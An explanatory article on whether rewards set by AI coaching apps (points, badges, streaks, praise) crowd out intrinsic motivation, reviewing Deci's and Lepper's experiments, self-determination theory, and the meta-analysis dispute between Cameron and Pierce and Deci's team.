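# AI coaches that set incentives for people, and the risk of crowding out motivation

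## Self-determination theory and the first experiments on rewards

An AI coach is software that uses machine learning, a planning algorithm or a language model to guide a person's learning, health or work. Language apps, running apps, maths tutors and to-do lists can all be AI coaches. Many reward effort with points, badges, praise, streaks (unbroken counts of active days) or sometimes money. Psychologists call these rewards extrinsic because they are separate from the activity that earns them. Intrinsic motivation means doing an activity because it is interesting or enjoyable in itself. Since the early 1970s, researchers have argued about whether extrinsic rewards can reduce intrinsic motivation. Economists call this reduction crowding out, and psychologists also call it the undermining effect.

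Suppose a woman runs three evenings a week because she likes running. She installs a coaching app that gives her 50 points for each run and a badge for every tenth, and for two months she runs four times a week. Then her subscription lapses and the points stop. She may keep running four times a week, go back to three, or find that running feels less worthwhile without points and drop to one. The last outcome is called crowding out, and the question is whether AI coaches cause it, in whom, and with which rewards.

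The answer may depend on how the system sets the reward. Many apps apply a fixed rule, such as giving every user 50 points per run. Others use an algorithm to choose the kind, size or timing of each user's reward and adjust it as data on that user come in. A conversational coach built on a language model may offer only praise, which it can word differently in every message. The classic experiments tested fixed payments, certificates and spoken praise. None tested rewards that an algorithm had tuned to maximise a particular person's activity, so their results are at best a starting point for understanding personalised rewards.

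### Paid puzzles and the free-choice measure

In the 1960s behaviourism dominated the psychology of motivation. Behaviourists explained behaviour by reinforcement, in which a rewarded action becomes more frequent and gradually returns to its earlier rate once the reward stops. This explained play and exploration poorly. Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico recall in *Beyond Reinforcement* that animals would endure pain or go without food for a chance to explore, and in some primate studies a reward disrupted the activity it was supposed to encourage.

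Edward Deci, a social psychologist then finishing his doctorate, asked what happens when people are paid to do something they already find interesting. Behaviourists and the organisational psychologists of the time expected money and interest to add together as motives, so behaviour would return to its old level when the payments stopped. Deci expected it to fall below that level.

Testing this required a way to measure intrinsic motivation on its own. While a payment is on offer, the time someone spends on a puzzle reflects both interest and pay, and an observer can't separate the two. A questionnaire would not have persuaded behaviourists, some of whom rejected any appeal to inner causes. Deci's solution was the free-choice measure, which is the number of seconds a person spends on the activity when alone, apparently unobserved, with other things to do and no reward for continuing. Most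 later laboratory work on the subject uses some version of this measure.

Deci reported three experiments in *Effects of externally mediated rewards on intrinsic motivation* (1971). In the puzzle experiment, 24 college students came to three sessions on separate days and assembled blocks into shapes that matched drawings. Halfway through a session the experimenter left the room for eight minutes on a pretext. Magazines lay about, along with more puzzles, and an observer secretly timed how long each student kept puzzling. Twelve students received $1 for each puzzle they solved in session two, then heard before session three that the budget had run out. The other twelve never heard of any money. Lavorata (2013), in *Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, sets out the comparison, in which T1 and T3 stand for free-choice time in sessions one and three:

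(T3 − T1 for the paid group) − (T3 − T1 for the unpaid group) = −77.6 seconds

The paid group's change was worse by about a sixth of the eight-minute break. With 24 people, the result was only marginally significant.

Deci then moved to a college newspaper, where two teams of four students wrote headlines on different schedules. Both teams thought Deci was a supervisor, and he timed their work. After four ordinary weeks, one team earned 50 cents a headline for three weeks, until the money supposedly ran out. After the payments stopped, the team that was never paid kept getting faster, while the team that had been paid hardly improved and tended to have more absences. The test is weak because there was only one team per condition, so any other difference between the teams could have produced the gap, and because speed at writing headlines is an indirect sign of enjoying the work.

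The remaining experiment repeated the puzzle design with praise in place of money. Students in the praise group heard that they had done very well or, if they failed, that the puzzle was hard and they had been making good progress. Their free-choice time held steady, while it fell in the group without praise. But the groups had differed at the start, and arts students responded differently from technical students.

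Even Ryan and colleagues, who belong to the school that Deci founded, call the findings shaky and doubt that a leading journal would publish them today. Calder and Staw (1975), in *The Interaction of intrinsic and extrinsic motivation*, listed methodological problems in Deci's work. By then Deci had published further experiments with a simpler design. He randomly assigned people to conditions and gave them a free-choice period after a single session. Paying people for solving puzzles again reduced how much they worked on puzzles later, but paying them just for turning up did not. Praise increased later work on puzzles only in men, which nobody had predicted.

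### The drawing experiment

Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett studied the question at a nursery school on the Stanford campus in 1973. They picked children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens, and 51 of them, aged three to five, completed the study. Each child drew for a few minutes with an adult. Some had agreed to draw to win a "Good Player" certificate with a gold seal and a ribbon. Others got the same certificate as a surprise at the end, and a third group neither expected nor received one.

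One to two weeks later, the pens were back in the classroom as one of several activities, with no certificate on offer. Observers behind a one-way mirror recorded what the children chose. Children who had drawn to earn the certificate spent 8.6% of their time on the pens, compared with 16.7% for children given no award and 18.1% for children given a surprise award.

The surprise group makes this a better experiment than Deci's. These children received the same certificate as the others, so neither owning a prize nor the pleasure of getting one can explain the drop. The other children, however, already expected the prize when they picked up the pens. In an AI coach, a progress bar that counts down to a badge is like the expected prize, and an unannounced badge is like the surprise one, although few badges are still a surprise after a few weeks of use.

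### Why a reward might reduce interest

Deci and Richard Ryan developed these results into self-determination theory, a general account of motivation based on three psychological needs. Competence is the sense of being effective and improving at something. Autonomy is the sense of being the source of one's own actions, or of acting in line with one's own values. Relatedness is the sense of being connected to other people, caring for them and being cared for in return. According to the theory, interest in an activity lasts only where a person's surroundings support these needs.

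Cognitive evaluation theory is the part of self-determination theory that deals with rewards. It builds on the psychologist Richard de Charms's distinction between people who feel like the origin of their actions and people who feel like pawns. Deci argued that every reward has a controlling aspect and an informational aspect. The controlling aspect is the pressure to behave in a certain way. A person who feels that pressure begins to see the cause of her behaviour as outside herself, so that she runs because of the points. Her sense of autonomy falls, and so does her interest. The informational aspect is the news that she is doing well, which raises her sense of competence and supports her interest. Most rewards carry some of both, and the net effect depends on which aspect the person notices more.

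Suppose the running app grants a badge for ten runs in a month. One version sends this message after the eighth run: "You must run twice more by Sunday or you lose your Gold badge. Don't let yourself down." The message sets a deadline, threatens a loss and tells the runner what she ought to do. She runs on Saturday because of it, and if she notices that, running feels a little less like her own choice. Another version waits until the month is over: "You ran ten times in June, and your usual route now takes you two minutes less than in May." This message gives her accurate information about her progress that she may not have known, without asking for another run, and the badge serves as a record of that progress.

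Experiments support the idea that wording matters, at least for praise. Ryan, Mims and Koestner found in 1983 that praise increased free-choice activity when it was informational but not when it was controlling. It is less clear whether good wording can keep a badge from reducing motivation. If the runner has known since the first of June that ten runs earn a badge, she has been running for an announced reward all month, as the children drew for their certificate, and a friendly message at the end does not change that. A digital badge also has no monetary value, which puts it somewhere between the dollar and the praise in Deci's experiments, and it is unclear from the theory which it resembles more.

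The contrast between objects and praise appears even in toddlers. Ryan and colleagues describe an experiment by Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello (2008) in which toddlers of about 20 months helped an adult in nearly 90% of cases when something lay out of reach. Each time they helped after that, some got a cube that worked a jingling toy, some got thanks, and some got no response. On a later visit, the toddlers who had earned cubes helped less often than either other group.

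In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, Deci and Ryan (1987) apply the same distinction beyond particular rewards, to whole settings and to the ways people pressure themselves. By that reasoning, a badge that puts little pressure on people by itself could feel controlling in an app full of warnings and countdowns.

### From pressure to endorsement

Much of what coaches help with is activities that few people enjoy, such as flossing or filing tax returns, where there is no intrinsic motivation for a reward to undermine. Self-determination theory explains these activities separately, through internalisation, the process by which someone comes to endorse a behaviour that she first did for outside reasons. *Designing for Sustained Motivation* (Alberts, Lyngs and Lukoff, 2024) describes the theory's four grades of extrinsic motivation.

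External regulation means acting to get a reward or meet a demand, as when a beginner runs only for points. Introjected regulation means acting to avoid guilt or anxiety, or to feel pride, as when she runs at eleven at night because she can't bear to break a streak. With identification, she sees the point of the behaviour and runs because she wants a healthy heart. With integrated regulation, she has also examined this aim and brought it into line with her other values. This still differs from intrinsic motivation, because she runs for what running brings her and may never enjoy it.

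Introjection is easy to mistake for real commitment. Deci, Ryan and Williams (1996) describe a hypothetical student who works very hard for a biology exam, though nobody forces her to. She explains that she felt she had no choice, and that she had to prove herself and live up to her family's standards. An observer would admire her diligence, and a coach that tracked only hours of study would count her as a success, but she worked out of duty, without any sense of doing it for herself.

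The self-determination theory website, on its page *Intrinsic Motivation*, describes most motivation as a mixture of intrinsic and several extrinsic kinds. So an added reward may change the proportions without replacing one motive with another.

Software designers have used the theory selectively. Alberts and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that apply it to behaviour-change technology and collected 50 design suggestions, 11 for autonomy, 22 for competence and 17 for relatedness. Most aimed to make the app more satisfying, and few helped users work out why the new behaviour mattered to them. People who enjoy the app more than the running will keep running only as long as they enjoy the app. This differs from crowding out, because the person may end up no worse off than before. In both cases, though, an observer would see the behaviour stop once the app is gone.

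### What the reward depends on

Cognitive evaluation theory also makes predictions about contingency, meaning what a person has to do to get a reward. A Stanford University teaching page, adapted from Ryan and Deci's textbook, uses the example of a maths class to explain the types of contingency.

| What the reward depends on | Example | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part (engagement) | A reward for spending a set time on problems | May undermine autonomy and competence |
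| Finishing (completion) | A reward for answering a set number of problems, right or wrong | May undermine autonomy and competence |
| Doing well (performance) | A reward for solving a set number correctly | May undermine autonomy; pupils who miss the standard may lose competence too |
| Beating others (competition) | A reward for the fastest correct solver | May undermine autonomy in the winner, and both autonomy and competence in the losers |
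| Nothing in the task (noncontingent) | A reward for coming to class | Unlikely to undermine interest in maths |

Each of these types has an equivalent in apps. A streak rewards users for taking part, lesson points for finishing, an accuracy bonus for doing well, and a weekly league for beating others. A free month at sign-up is given regardless of what the user does next.

Rewards for performance are a difficult case because they put pressure on people and also give them information about how well they are doing. A bonus for nine correct answers out of ten sets a condition to meet, but earning it is also evidence that one knows the material. The theory gives no formula for weighing the two effects. In one experiment from 2010, the pressure seems to have outweighed the information. Murayama, Matsumoto, Izuma and Matsumoto had people play a stopwatch game in a brain scanner, where they had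 to react at the right moment. Half expected money for each success, and half received a comparable sum as a surprise. In the free periods that followed, players who had worked for the money played less. Ryan and colleagues report that these players also showed less activity in brain regions that respond to reward during a second session, when no money was on offer. Rival meta-analyses disagree about how large such effects are across all the experiments, and whether performance rewards should be counted as harmful at all.

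### Rival explanations

Lepper, Greene and Nisbett explained their result with self-perception theory rather than psychological needs. According to this theory, people often infer their own motives as an onlooker would, from what they did and the circumstances. A child who draws when no prize is offered concludes that she likes drawing. If she is promised a certificate, she has a second sufficient reason to draw and gives less weight to the first. Psychologists call this overjustification. It explains the result for the surprise group, because a reward the children did not expect cannot have been their reason for drawing. It is less able than cognitive evaluation theory to explain why two wordings of the same praise would have different effects.

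A simpler possibility is that people turn away from an activity that used to pay because it seems worse by contrast once the payment stops. If contrast fully explained the dip, it might well pass as the memory of payment faded, and researchers who tested people a few minutes after the last reward could mistake disappointment for lost interest. The drawing experiment is less open to this objection than the puzzle research because it left a gap of a week or more before the test. Economists have their own models, in which people can also learn something from a payment about the task or about whoever is paying.

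Bardach and Murayama (2025), in *The role of rewards in motivation*, go further and question the division between intrinsic and extrinsic motivation. Kou Murayama also led the stopwatch experiment, so he is not denying that undermining occurs. They treat the pleasure of finding something out as a reward like any other. A learner notices a gap in her knowledge, expects an answer to be satisfying, and looks for it. The satisfaction of finding it makes her more likely to look again. What she learns also reveals new gaps, makes the subject seem more important, and makes the next piece easier to understand, so the process can sustain itself.

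Points or stickers can help a learner who would otherwise never start, and so never reach those satisfactions. She studies for the stickers, picks up some knowledge, and may begin to find the subject rewarding. Bardach and Murayama call this motivation transformation. It directly contradicts self-determination theory, in which people can come to fully endorse an extrinsic motivation, but it never turns into enjoyment of the activity for its own sake. The reward-learning account allows this change because the brain handles both kinds of reward in largely the same network. The brain evidence is weaker support than it may appear, since two rewards can share a network without one motive growing into the other. Bardach and Murayama describe the idea as still theoretical, with little direct evidence. They cite a study in which people who were promised a bonus enjoyed the task more than they had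 expected to, and note another with contrary findings.

The accounts mostly agree, however, about the woman who already likes running. Bardach and Murayama also hold that a conspicuous reward can draw attention away from the pleasure of an activity and so interrupt a loop that is working well. The two sides disagree mainly about beginners and people who are bored. For them, self-determination theorists would stress reasons and choice, while reward-learning theorists would be more willing to start with stickers.

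If the same points help a reluctant beginner and harm an enthusiast, a fixed rule will be wrong for one of them. Software that adjusted rewards to each learner's stage could in principle do better. Bardach and Murayama suggest such systems, with teachers closely involved, but say nobody yet knows when to stop the rewards or whether there is a clear moment to do so. An algorithm that only maximises activity would not help find that moment, because withdrawing a reward that works reduces activity in the short term.

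### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Arguments about rewards often go wrong because people are discussing different results. An app's own statistics show performance during the reward, such as runs per week while points are on offer. Deci never denied that rewards can raise this performance, so a rise in runs doesn't show whether the points crowd out motivation.

Measuring behaviour after a reward ends requires a removal phase, when the points or the coach are gone but someone still counts the runs. The rewarded people have to be compared with people who never had the reward, since interest in most things fades with time anyway. If behaviour returns to its starting level, the reward had no lasting effect. It is crowding out only if behaviour falls below that level, relative to the comparison group.

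Reported interest is what people say when researchers ask whether they enjoy an activity, and it may not match what they do. *Ego-involved persistence* (1991) presents experiments in which some participants felt that their self-esteem depended on the result, while others were simply absorbed in the task. When they got no feedback on how they had done, the participants with their self-esteem at stake tended to persist longer in the free-choice period. Their persistence did not correlate with how much interest or choice they reported, whereas the others' persistence did. They seem to have kept going to find out whether they were any good at the task. The free-choice measure, designed to isolate intrinsic motivation, therefore also picks up persistence driven by guilt and wounded pride. This is a serious flaw for research on streaks, which may work through those feelings.

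A person is autonomous when she acts from aims she endorses on reflection, and her autonomy can change independently of her habits and interests. Suppose a runner still goes out late at night, long after the app has gone, because missing a day makes her feel like a failure. She has kept the habit but lost some of her autonomy. Another runner might quit when the points stop because she has thought about it and prefers to swim. She is less interested in running, but her autonomy is intact. Judging the two women's autonomy from a log of their runs would rank them in the wrong order. The only way to find out is to ask why they run or why they stopped.

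## The dispute between the meta-analyses

By the early 1990s, psychologists had run about a hundred experiments in the style of Deci's puzzles and the nursery-school certificates. Some rewarded groups later did less of the activity than unrewarded ones, some did more, and many showed no clear difference. A meta-analysis combines such results into one estimate. The analyst expresses each result as an effect size d, the rewarded group's average minus the unrewarded group's average, divided by the standard deviation. She then averages the effect sizes, giving larger experiments more weight. A negative d means that the rewarded group later did less of the activity or liked it less. At d = −0.40, about two-thirds of unrewarded people carry on longer than the average rewarded person.

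Between 1994 and 2001, two groups of researchers pooled many of the same experiments and reached opposite conclusions about tangible rewards, such as money, prizes and certificates. The groups differed on which experiments to group together and which participants to compare. Analysts have to make these decisions before averaging the results.

### The case that rewards do little harm

Judy Cameron and David Pierce, of the University of Alberta, started the dispute with a meta-analysis in 1994. Two smaller meta-analyses had already found that rewards undermined intrinsic motivation. Lehtivuori (2023) reports in a doctoral dissertation, *When do extrinsic rewards undermine intrinsic motivation?*, that the one published in 1992 put the effect of money on students' later free-choice behaviour at d = −0.50, from 16 experiments. Cameron and Pierce objected that many of the comparisons in these earlier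 reviews were between two rewarded groups, with no unrewarded group.

Cameron and Pierce's main analysis covered 96 experiments that included an unrewarded group. Across all rewards, they found almost no effect on free-choice time (d = −0.04) and slightly better attitudes to the task (d = +0.14). Praise improved both measures. Tangible rewards reduced free-choice time, but when Cameron and Pierce divided them by contingency, only rewards for simply taking part had a reliable negative effect. They told teachers there was no reason to avoid incentive schemes and recommended that psychologists abandon cognitive evaluation theory.

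Eisenberger and Cameron (1996), in *Detrimental Effects of Reward*, went further and called the harm a myth, saying it arises only under "highly restricted, easily avoidable conditions". They also thought Cameron and Pierce's figures counted against Deci's explanation that control damages interest. If he were right, a dollar for each solved puzzle should do at least as much damage as a dollar for sitting at the table, but in those figures it did less. They suggested learned helplessness instead, in which people who get the same reward whatever they do learn that they can't influence it and stop trying.

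Eisenberger and Cameron thought even this remaining effect might be temporary, caused by disappointment that the prizes had stopped or by tiredness after a long spell of drawing. They therefore looked at experiments that rewarded people over many sessions and then observed them over many unrewarded ones. Four such studies found that interest did not fall below its starting level, but they had no unrewarded group to show how it would have changed without rewards. Two others did have a comparison group. One found a fall only among children rewarded for the maths activities they liked least, the opposite of what Deci's theory would predict. The other, a replication with a proper unrewarded group, found no fall.

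The laboratory findings are hard to apply to apps because most of the pooled experiments gave one reward in one session, while an app gives points daily for months.

### The critics redo the analysis

Three critical commentaries followed in 1996. In *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic rewards*, Lepper, Keavney and Drake accused Cameron and Pierce of misusing meta-analysis throughout and called their conclusion too simple to be useful. The critics particularly disliked the estimate that combined all types of reward. In *The Debate About Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation*, Cameron and Pierce (1996) replied that this estimate answered a question people were asking. Textbooks and newspapers were telling teachers that rewards in general turn play into work, and a teacher considering an incentive scheme wants to know whether that is true. They added that their data were open to anyone, and that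 their critics had complained about the results instead of reanalysing the data.

Deci, with Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan, responded with *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards* (1999), which covers 128 experiments. They included only tasks that people found at least moderately interesting, measurements taken after the reward had clearly ended, and experiments with what they judged a suitable unrewarded group. They also included unpublished dissertations, which Cameron and Pierce had left out, and discarded about 4% of the effects as outliers, compared with about 20% for Cameron and Pierce.

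The table sets the two analyses side by side. An asterisk marks an effect that is statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Reward | Free choice: Cameron and Pierce | Free choice: Deci and colleagues | Reported interest: Cameron and Pierce | Reported interest: Deci and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards together | −0.04 | −0.24* | +0.14* | +0.04 |
| Praise | +0.38* | +0.33* | +0.39* | +0.31* |
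| Tangible, unexpected | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.06 | +0.05 |
| Tangible, for taking part | −0.29* | −0.40* | +0.08 | −0.15* |
| Tangible, for finishing | −0.12 | −0.36* | −0.05 | −0.17* |
| Tangible, for doing well | −0.13 | −0.28* | +0.19* | −0.01 |

The results are closer than the papers' titles suggest. Both teams found that praise raises free choice, surprise rewards make no difference to it, and rewards for taking part lower it. Both also have negative figures for rewards for finishing and for doing well, although in Cameron and Pierce's analysis these could be due to chance. The main differences are in those two rows and in the columns for reported interest.

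The top row attracted much of the argument but is the least informative. Praise raises the average and prizes lower it, so the result depends on how many experiments of each kind researchers happened to run. Deci, Koestner and Ryan (2001), in *Extrinsic Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation in Education*, wrote that the calculation was in a sense meaningless and that they had done it only for comparison.

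### Dull tasks and interesting ones

Deci's team's most prominent complaint was that Cameron and Pierce had mixed interesting tasks with boring ones, which could hide an effect. Suppose researchers give some people puzzles, which they enjoy, and others buttons to sort, which they don't. For each task, the researchers pay 100 people and leave another 100 unpaid, then later time how long everyone continues without pay. The standard deviation is 100 seconds in every group.

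Puzzles: paid 160 seconds, unpaid 200 seconds, so d = (160 − 200) / 100 = −0.40

Buttons: paid 150 seconds, unpaid 120 seconds, so d = (150 − 120) / 100 = +0.30

Both tasks together: d = (−0.40 + 0.30) / 2 = −0.05

With groups of this size, the loss on puzzles and the gain on buttons are both statistically significant, but the average isn't. An analyst who saw only the average would report that payment makes no difference, which is false for both tasks.

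Something like this occurs in the real data. Deci and colleagues found 11 experiments that measured free choice on both an interesting and a dull task. Tangible rewards had a large negative effect on the interesting tasks (d = −0.68) and a small positive effect on the dull tasks (d = +0.18) that might have been due to chance. A simple average of the two would be −0.25.

But the dull tasks can't be the main reason the two meta-analyses disagree. When Deci's team put those tasks back into their full analysis, every negative effect on free choice remained. The only effect that disappeared was that of rewards for finishing a task on reported interest. Most of the disagreement must come from other decisions that received less attention.

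### Who counts as unrewarded

Researchers in a 1976 experiment compared rewarded children with several unrewarded groups. In one of these, the experimenter sat alone with a young child, avoided eye contact and ignored the child's attempts to interact. The researchers described this as uncomfortable, even painful, for both experimenter and child, and said this group was not the right comparison. Children in it later chose the activity much less than the other unrewarded children. According to Deci's team, Cameron and Pierce used this group as their baseline, which would make the rewarded children look well motivated by comparison.

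A harder question arises with rewards for doing well, since these also bring good news about one's ability. If the unrewarded group hears nothing about its performance, the comparison measures the reward and the good news together. If the unrewarded group hears the same news, it measures the reward alone. Neither comparison is wrong, but they answer different questions. Deci's team separated them:

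| People who got the reward | What the unrewarded group heard | Effect on free choice | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone got the full reward | Nothing | −0.15* | 18 |
| Some got less than the full reward | Nothing | −0.88* | 6 |
| Everyone got the full reward | The same good news | −0.20* | 10 |
| People got a small reward or none for doing badly | The same bad news | −0.03 | 3 |

The figure of −0.88 is the largest harm in the meta-analysis by Deci and colleagues. It comes from the arrangement closest to ordinary life, in which the best performers get the most and others get little or nothing. In most experiments on performance rewards, everyone received the reward as if they had done very well. Deci and colleagues conclude that the research greatly underestimates the harm, because under a real rule that rewards only the top fifth, four people in five would learn that they had fallen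 short.

In their last row, where the unrewarded people also heard that they had done badly, the reward made almost no further difference. The damage may therefore come mostly from the bad news and only slightly from the prize. This is a guess, because one row has only three experiments and the other has six. If it is right, removing the prizes from an app's weekly league would not help much as long as everyone could still see who came last.

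### What counts as finishing

The two sides also classified some of the same experiments differently. In the appendix to their 2001 article, Deci's team list each study and note where their coding differs from Cameron and Pierce's. Some of the disagreements depend on a few words in the instructions. One experiment rewarded people if they worked with a puzzle for at least eight minutes. Deci's team called this a reward for taking part, while Cameron and Pierce had treated it as a reward unconnected with the task. In another, children earned a reward for reading as far as a bookmark. Deci's team counted this as a reward for finishing. Cameron and Pierce counted it as a reward for taking part, although they had classified the reward as one for finishing in another study with the same instructions.

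At least seven experiments moved in this way from Cameron and Pierce's "taking part" category to Deci's "finishing" category. Cameron and Pierce's finishing category had only eight experiments on free choice, while Deci's had twenty. This probably explains much of the gap in that row of the table, since a real effect is hard to detect in a small category.

The appendix also lists plain errors. For one study, Cameron and Pierce reported an effect on interest of d = 2.80, where Deci's team calculated 0.22. Cameron and Pierce, in turn, said they had followed Deci and Ryan's own definitions, and that a rival meta-analysis from 1995 had found harm from performance rewards because six of the seven experiments it put in that category didn't belong there.

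For an AI coach, the first classification problem is whether its rewards count as tangible at all. Deci's team count trophies and "good player" awards as tangible because they are symbols given for an activity. Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of reward strategies in gamified learning on academic performance*, call virtual points and badges intangible. A badge on a phone therefore belongs either with the rewards that do the most harm or outside the dispute, depending on which scheme one uses.

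### Doing less and liking it less

Tangible rewards reduced people's free-choice behaviour much more clearly than their reported interest. Even in Deci's analysis, the effect of all tangible rewards was −0.34 on free choice and −0.07 on reported interest. Cameron and Pierce took this to mean that rewarded pupils like their schoolwork as much as other pupils do but spend slightly less free time on it. Deci's team relied more on behaviour, and there are reasons to prefer it. People filling in a questionnaire may want to please the experimenter, or may never have thought about how interesting the task was.

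The gap still weakens the claim that rewards destroy enjoyment. People who enjoyed an activity much less would probably notice and report at least some of the change. Tiredness or disappointment could make them do less of the activity without changing their opinion of it. Deci's team tested this by sorting the experiments on children by when the free-choice period took place. The effect was between −0.40 and −0.53 whether researchers observed the children immediately, a few days later or at least a week later. If anything, it was strongest after a week, when a tired child would have recovered. So the drop in behaviour seems to last, at least in children after a short spell of reward, but it is less clear that a loss of enjoyment causes it.

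Reported interest can also rise without an increase in motivation to continue. Lehtivuori describes a 2013 experiment by Pulfrey, Darnon and Butera in which the prospect of a grade improved students' performance, and better performance raised the interest they reported, but they were no more motivated to continue afterwards. An AI coach that relied on a weekly question about enjoyment would have recorded the grade as a success.

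### The exchanges of 1999 and 2001

*Effects of reward on intrinsic motivation* (Eisenberger, Pierce and Cameron, 1999), one of two commentaries published with the 1999 meta-analysis, presented new analyses in which the effect of a reward depended on the standard people had to meet. Rewards for meeting a vague standard reduced free choice. Rewards for reaching a fixed score left it unchanged and raised reported interest, and rewards for beating other people raised both. Eisenberger and colleagues proposed that people infer from a reward how much the task matters. Rewarding any effort at all suggests that the task is trivial, whereas rewarding a specific and difficult achievement suggests that it matters. On this account, 50 points for opening a running app would do more harm than a badge for a first ten kilometres in under an hour.

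They also reported that rewards increase people's sense of self-determination, which would remove the central mechanism of Deci's theory. Deci, Koestner and Ryan replied in *The undermining effect is a reality after all* that their opponents had confused locus of control with locus of causality. Locus of control is whether a person believes that results depend on what she does, while locus of causality is whether she feels that the action comes from her. A fruit picker paid by the basket knows how to earn more, so she has plenty of control, but she may feel that she picks only because of the pay.

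Later experiments from both camps support the distinction, and few other findings in this literature have come from both. Lehtivuori reports that Houlfort and colleagues in 2002 and Cameron and colleagues in 2005 both found that rewards for performance made people feel more pressured but didn't change their sense of having a choice.

Deci's team accepted only one new result about beating others as reliable, and it rested on six studies. It was that people who expect to be judged by high standards are less motivated without a reward than with one. This is a much narrower claim than that competition is good for interest. It also fits the figure of −0.88, since the people who got the reward in these experiments were mostly told they had won.

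In their last major contribution, *Pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation* (2001), Cameron, Banko and Pierce stopped pooling dull and interesting tasks. They reported that rewards increase later free-choice activity on dull tasks. On interesting tasks, they found that tangible rewards did harm when people expected them and the rewards were only loosely tied to performance. Rewards tied to a level of performance either raised motivation or left it unchanged. For this analysis, they replaced Deci's four categories of reward with seven, separating, for example, a reward for finishing from a reward for each unit solved, and a reward for passing a set score from one for beating others. Lehtivuori notes that they used mostly the same experiments as Deci's team, and Bai and colleagues suggest that the different categories may explain the different results.

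In *The pervasive negative effects of rewards on intrinsic motivation*, Deci, Ryan and Koestner (2001) responded to an earlier outline of this work. They said that it appeared to contain the same types of error as the group's previous three attempts, and they counted it as the group's fourth theory of why rewards have the effects they do. The complaint has some force, because researchers who choose new categories after seeing the results of the old ones can nearly always find a set in which the harm appears only in a few conditions. But the complaint also applies to Deci's team, who by their own account noticed the difference between children and students only when they inspected the data.

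The other 1999 commentary, on the "uses and abuses of meta-analysis", questioned the method both sides were using. Mark Lepper, who had led the drawing experiment, wrote it with Jennifer Henderlong and Isabelle Gingras, and Deci's team agreed that the pitfalls it described were real. Lepper had already argued in 1996 that there is no general effect of rewards to estimate. Researchers had designed many of these experiments to show that a reward harms in one condition and helps in another, and averaging the two conditions hides that difference. A pooled figure also reflects what psychologists chose to study, which was mostly small prizes for children who already liked the activity, so it does not describe the rewards people encounter in everyday life.

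### What both sides accept

By 2001 the two camps agreed on more than they acknowledged. Praise does not reduce motivation on average, and it often increases it. Unexpected rewards don't reduce motivation either. Rewards don't undermine interest in tasks that people find dull, although Cameron's side believes they help and Deci's side thinks there is no good evidence of that. If people expect a tangible reward just for working on something they already enjoy, they tend to do less of it in their free time once the reward is gone.

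The last of these describes a common design in coaching apps, a fixed number of points per session. Cameron and Pierce considered it easy to avoid, since a teacher can tie the reward to successful work. A language app can do the same, but it is harder for a running or meditation app, which is mainly meant to get people to turn up.

In Deci's analysis, rewards for taking part reduced free choice about twice as much in children (−0.43) as in students (−0.21). Praise clearly raised it in students (+0.43) but not reliably in children (+0.11). Most adults who use a fitness app therefore seem to be at less risk than a seven-year-old who uses a maths app.

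Researchers still dispute the effect of controlling praise. From only five studies, Deci's team found that praise worded as information increased free-choice behavior (+0.66) and praise worded as pressure reduced it (−0.44). Cameron and Pierce thought there were too few such studies to pool, and pointed out that most lacked a no-feedback control group. Five studies from before 1997 are weak evidence for deciding how a chatbot should word its praise, especially when it can give either kind thousands of times a day.

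### How many people an experiment needs

One reason these experiments conflicted is that most were too small. Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect an effect that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and they usually call a result significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction (the two-sided 5% test). To clear that bar four times out of five, the true effect has to be about 0.84 standard errors beyond it, or 2.80 in all. With n people in each of two groups, the standard error of d is roughly √(2/n). Setting d equal to 2.80 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives

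n per group ≈ 15.7 / d²

A study needs about 98 people in each group to detect an effect of 0.40, Deci's figure for rewards for taking part. It needs 200 per group to detect an effect of 0.28, his figure for rewards for doing well, and about 700 to detect the effect of 0.15 on reported interest.

Deci's first puzzle experiment had 12 people in each group. If the true effect was −0.40, the experiment had roughly a one in six chance of detecting it. The result could be significant only if the measured effect was about 0.8 or more in size, twice the true effect. Significant results from small experiments therefore overestimate the effect, and if journals prefer to publish significant results, which is called publication bias, an average of published experiments will overestimate it too.

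The same arithmetic applies to studies that find no harm. A trial of an AI coach with 50 people in each group has about an even chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, and about one chance in nine of detecting an effect of 0.15. If its designers report that motivation did not fall after the coach was withdrawn, their result is weak evidence that the coach did no harm.

### Work since 2001

*Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance* (Cerasoli, Nicklin and Ford, 2014) moved the discussion from free choice to performance. According to Lehtivuori, intrinsic motivation correlated with performance at about 0.45 when incentives were only indirectly tied to performance, and at about 0.30 when they were directly tied. This difference doesn't show that rewards undermine motivation or that they support it, though researchers have cited it as evidence for both. Pay by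 results might have reduced people's interest, or it might have given bored people a reason to work as hard as keen ones, which would weaken the correlation without reducing anyone's interest. Lehtivuori also found apparent coding mistakes, including studies classed as having strong incentives in which students got only course credit for turning up.

His own meta-analysis of the laboratory experiments is the most recent large one known. It covers 142 experiments from 125 published articles. Its figures for free choice are close to Deci's: −0.42 for rewards for taking part, −0.48 for rewards for finishing, −0.24 for rewards for doing well and +0.33 for positive feedback. Its results for reported interest support Deci less. Only rewards for taking part had a negative effect (−0.16), and rewards for doing well had a small positive one (+0.11), which is closer to Cameron and Pierce's findings.

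Lehtivuori's analysis isn't an independent test of the earlier dispute. He counts himself among Finland's self-determination theory scholars and deliberately followed Deci's categories and procedure, so he was likely to reproduce any result that depended on them. He does add evidence that the behavioural effect doesn't depend on a few early studies or on one team's calculations. He also pooled 42 samples of employees and found no reliable link between performance pay and intrinsic motivation at work (a correlation of 0.05). Where employees saw the pay as more controlling than informative, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.10). These were surveys, so they can't establish causation.

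Publication bias is a more serious worry for Lehtivuori's analysis than for Deci's, because Lehtivuori searched only published articles. Deci's team included dissertations, and entered an effect as zero when a study gave too little information to calculate it. Lehtivuori checked for bias by plotting effect sizes against the precision of each study. If small studies with unwelcome results are missing, the plot is lopsided, and a standard correction adds hypothetical studies to balance it. For free choice, the plot for rewards given for taking part needed no added studies, but the plots for rewards given for finishing and for doing well did. The result for taking part is mildly reassuring about the evidence for the one harm that both camps accept, although the method often misses bias.

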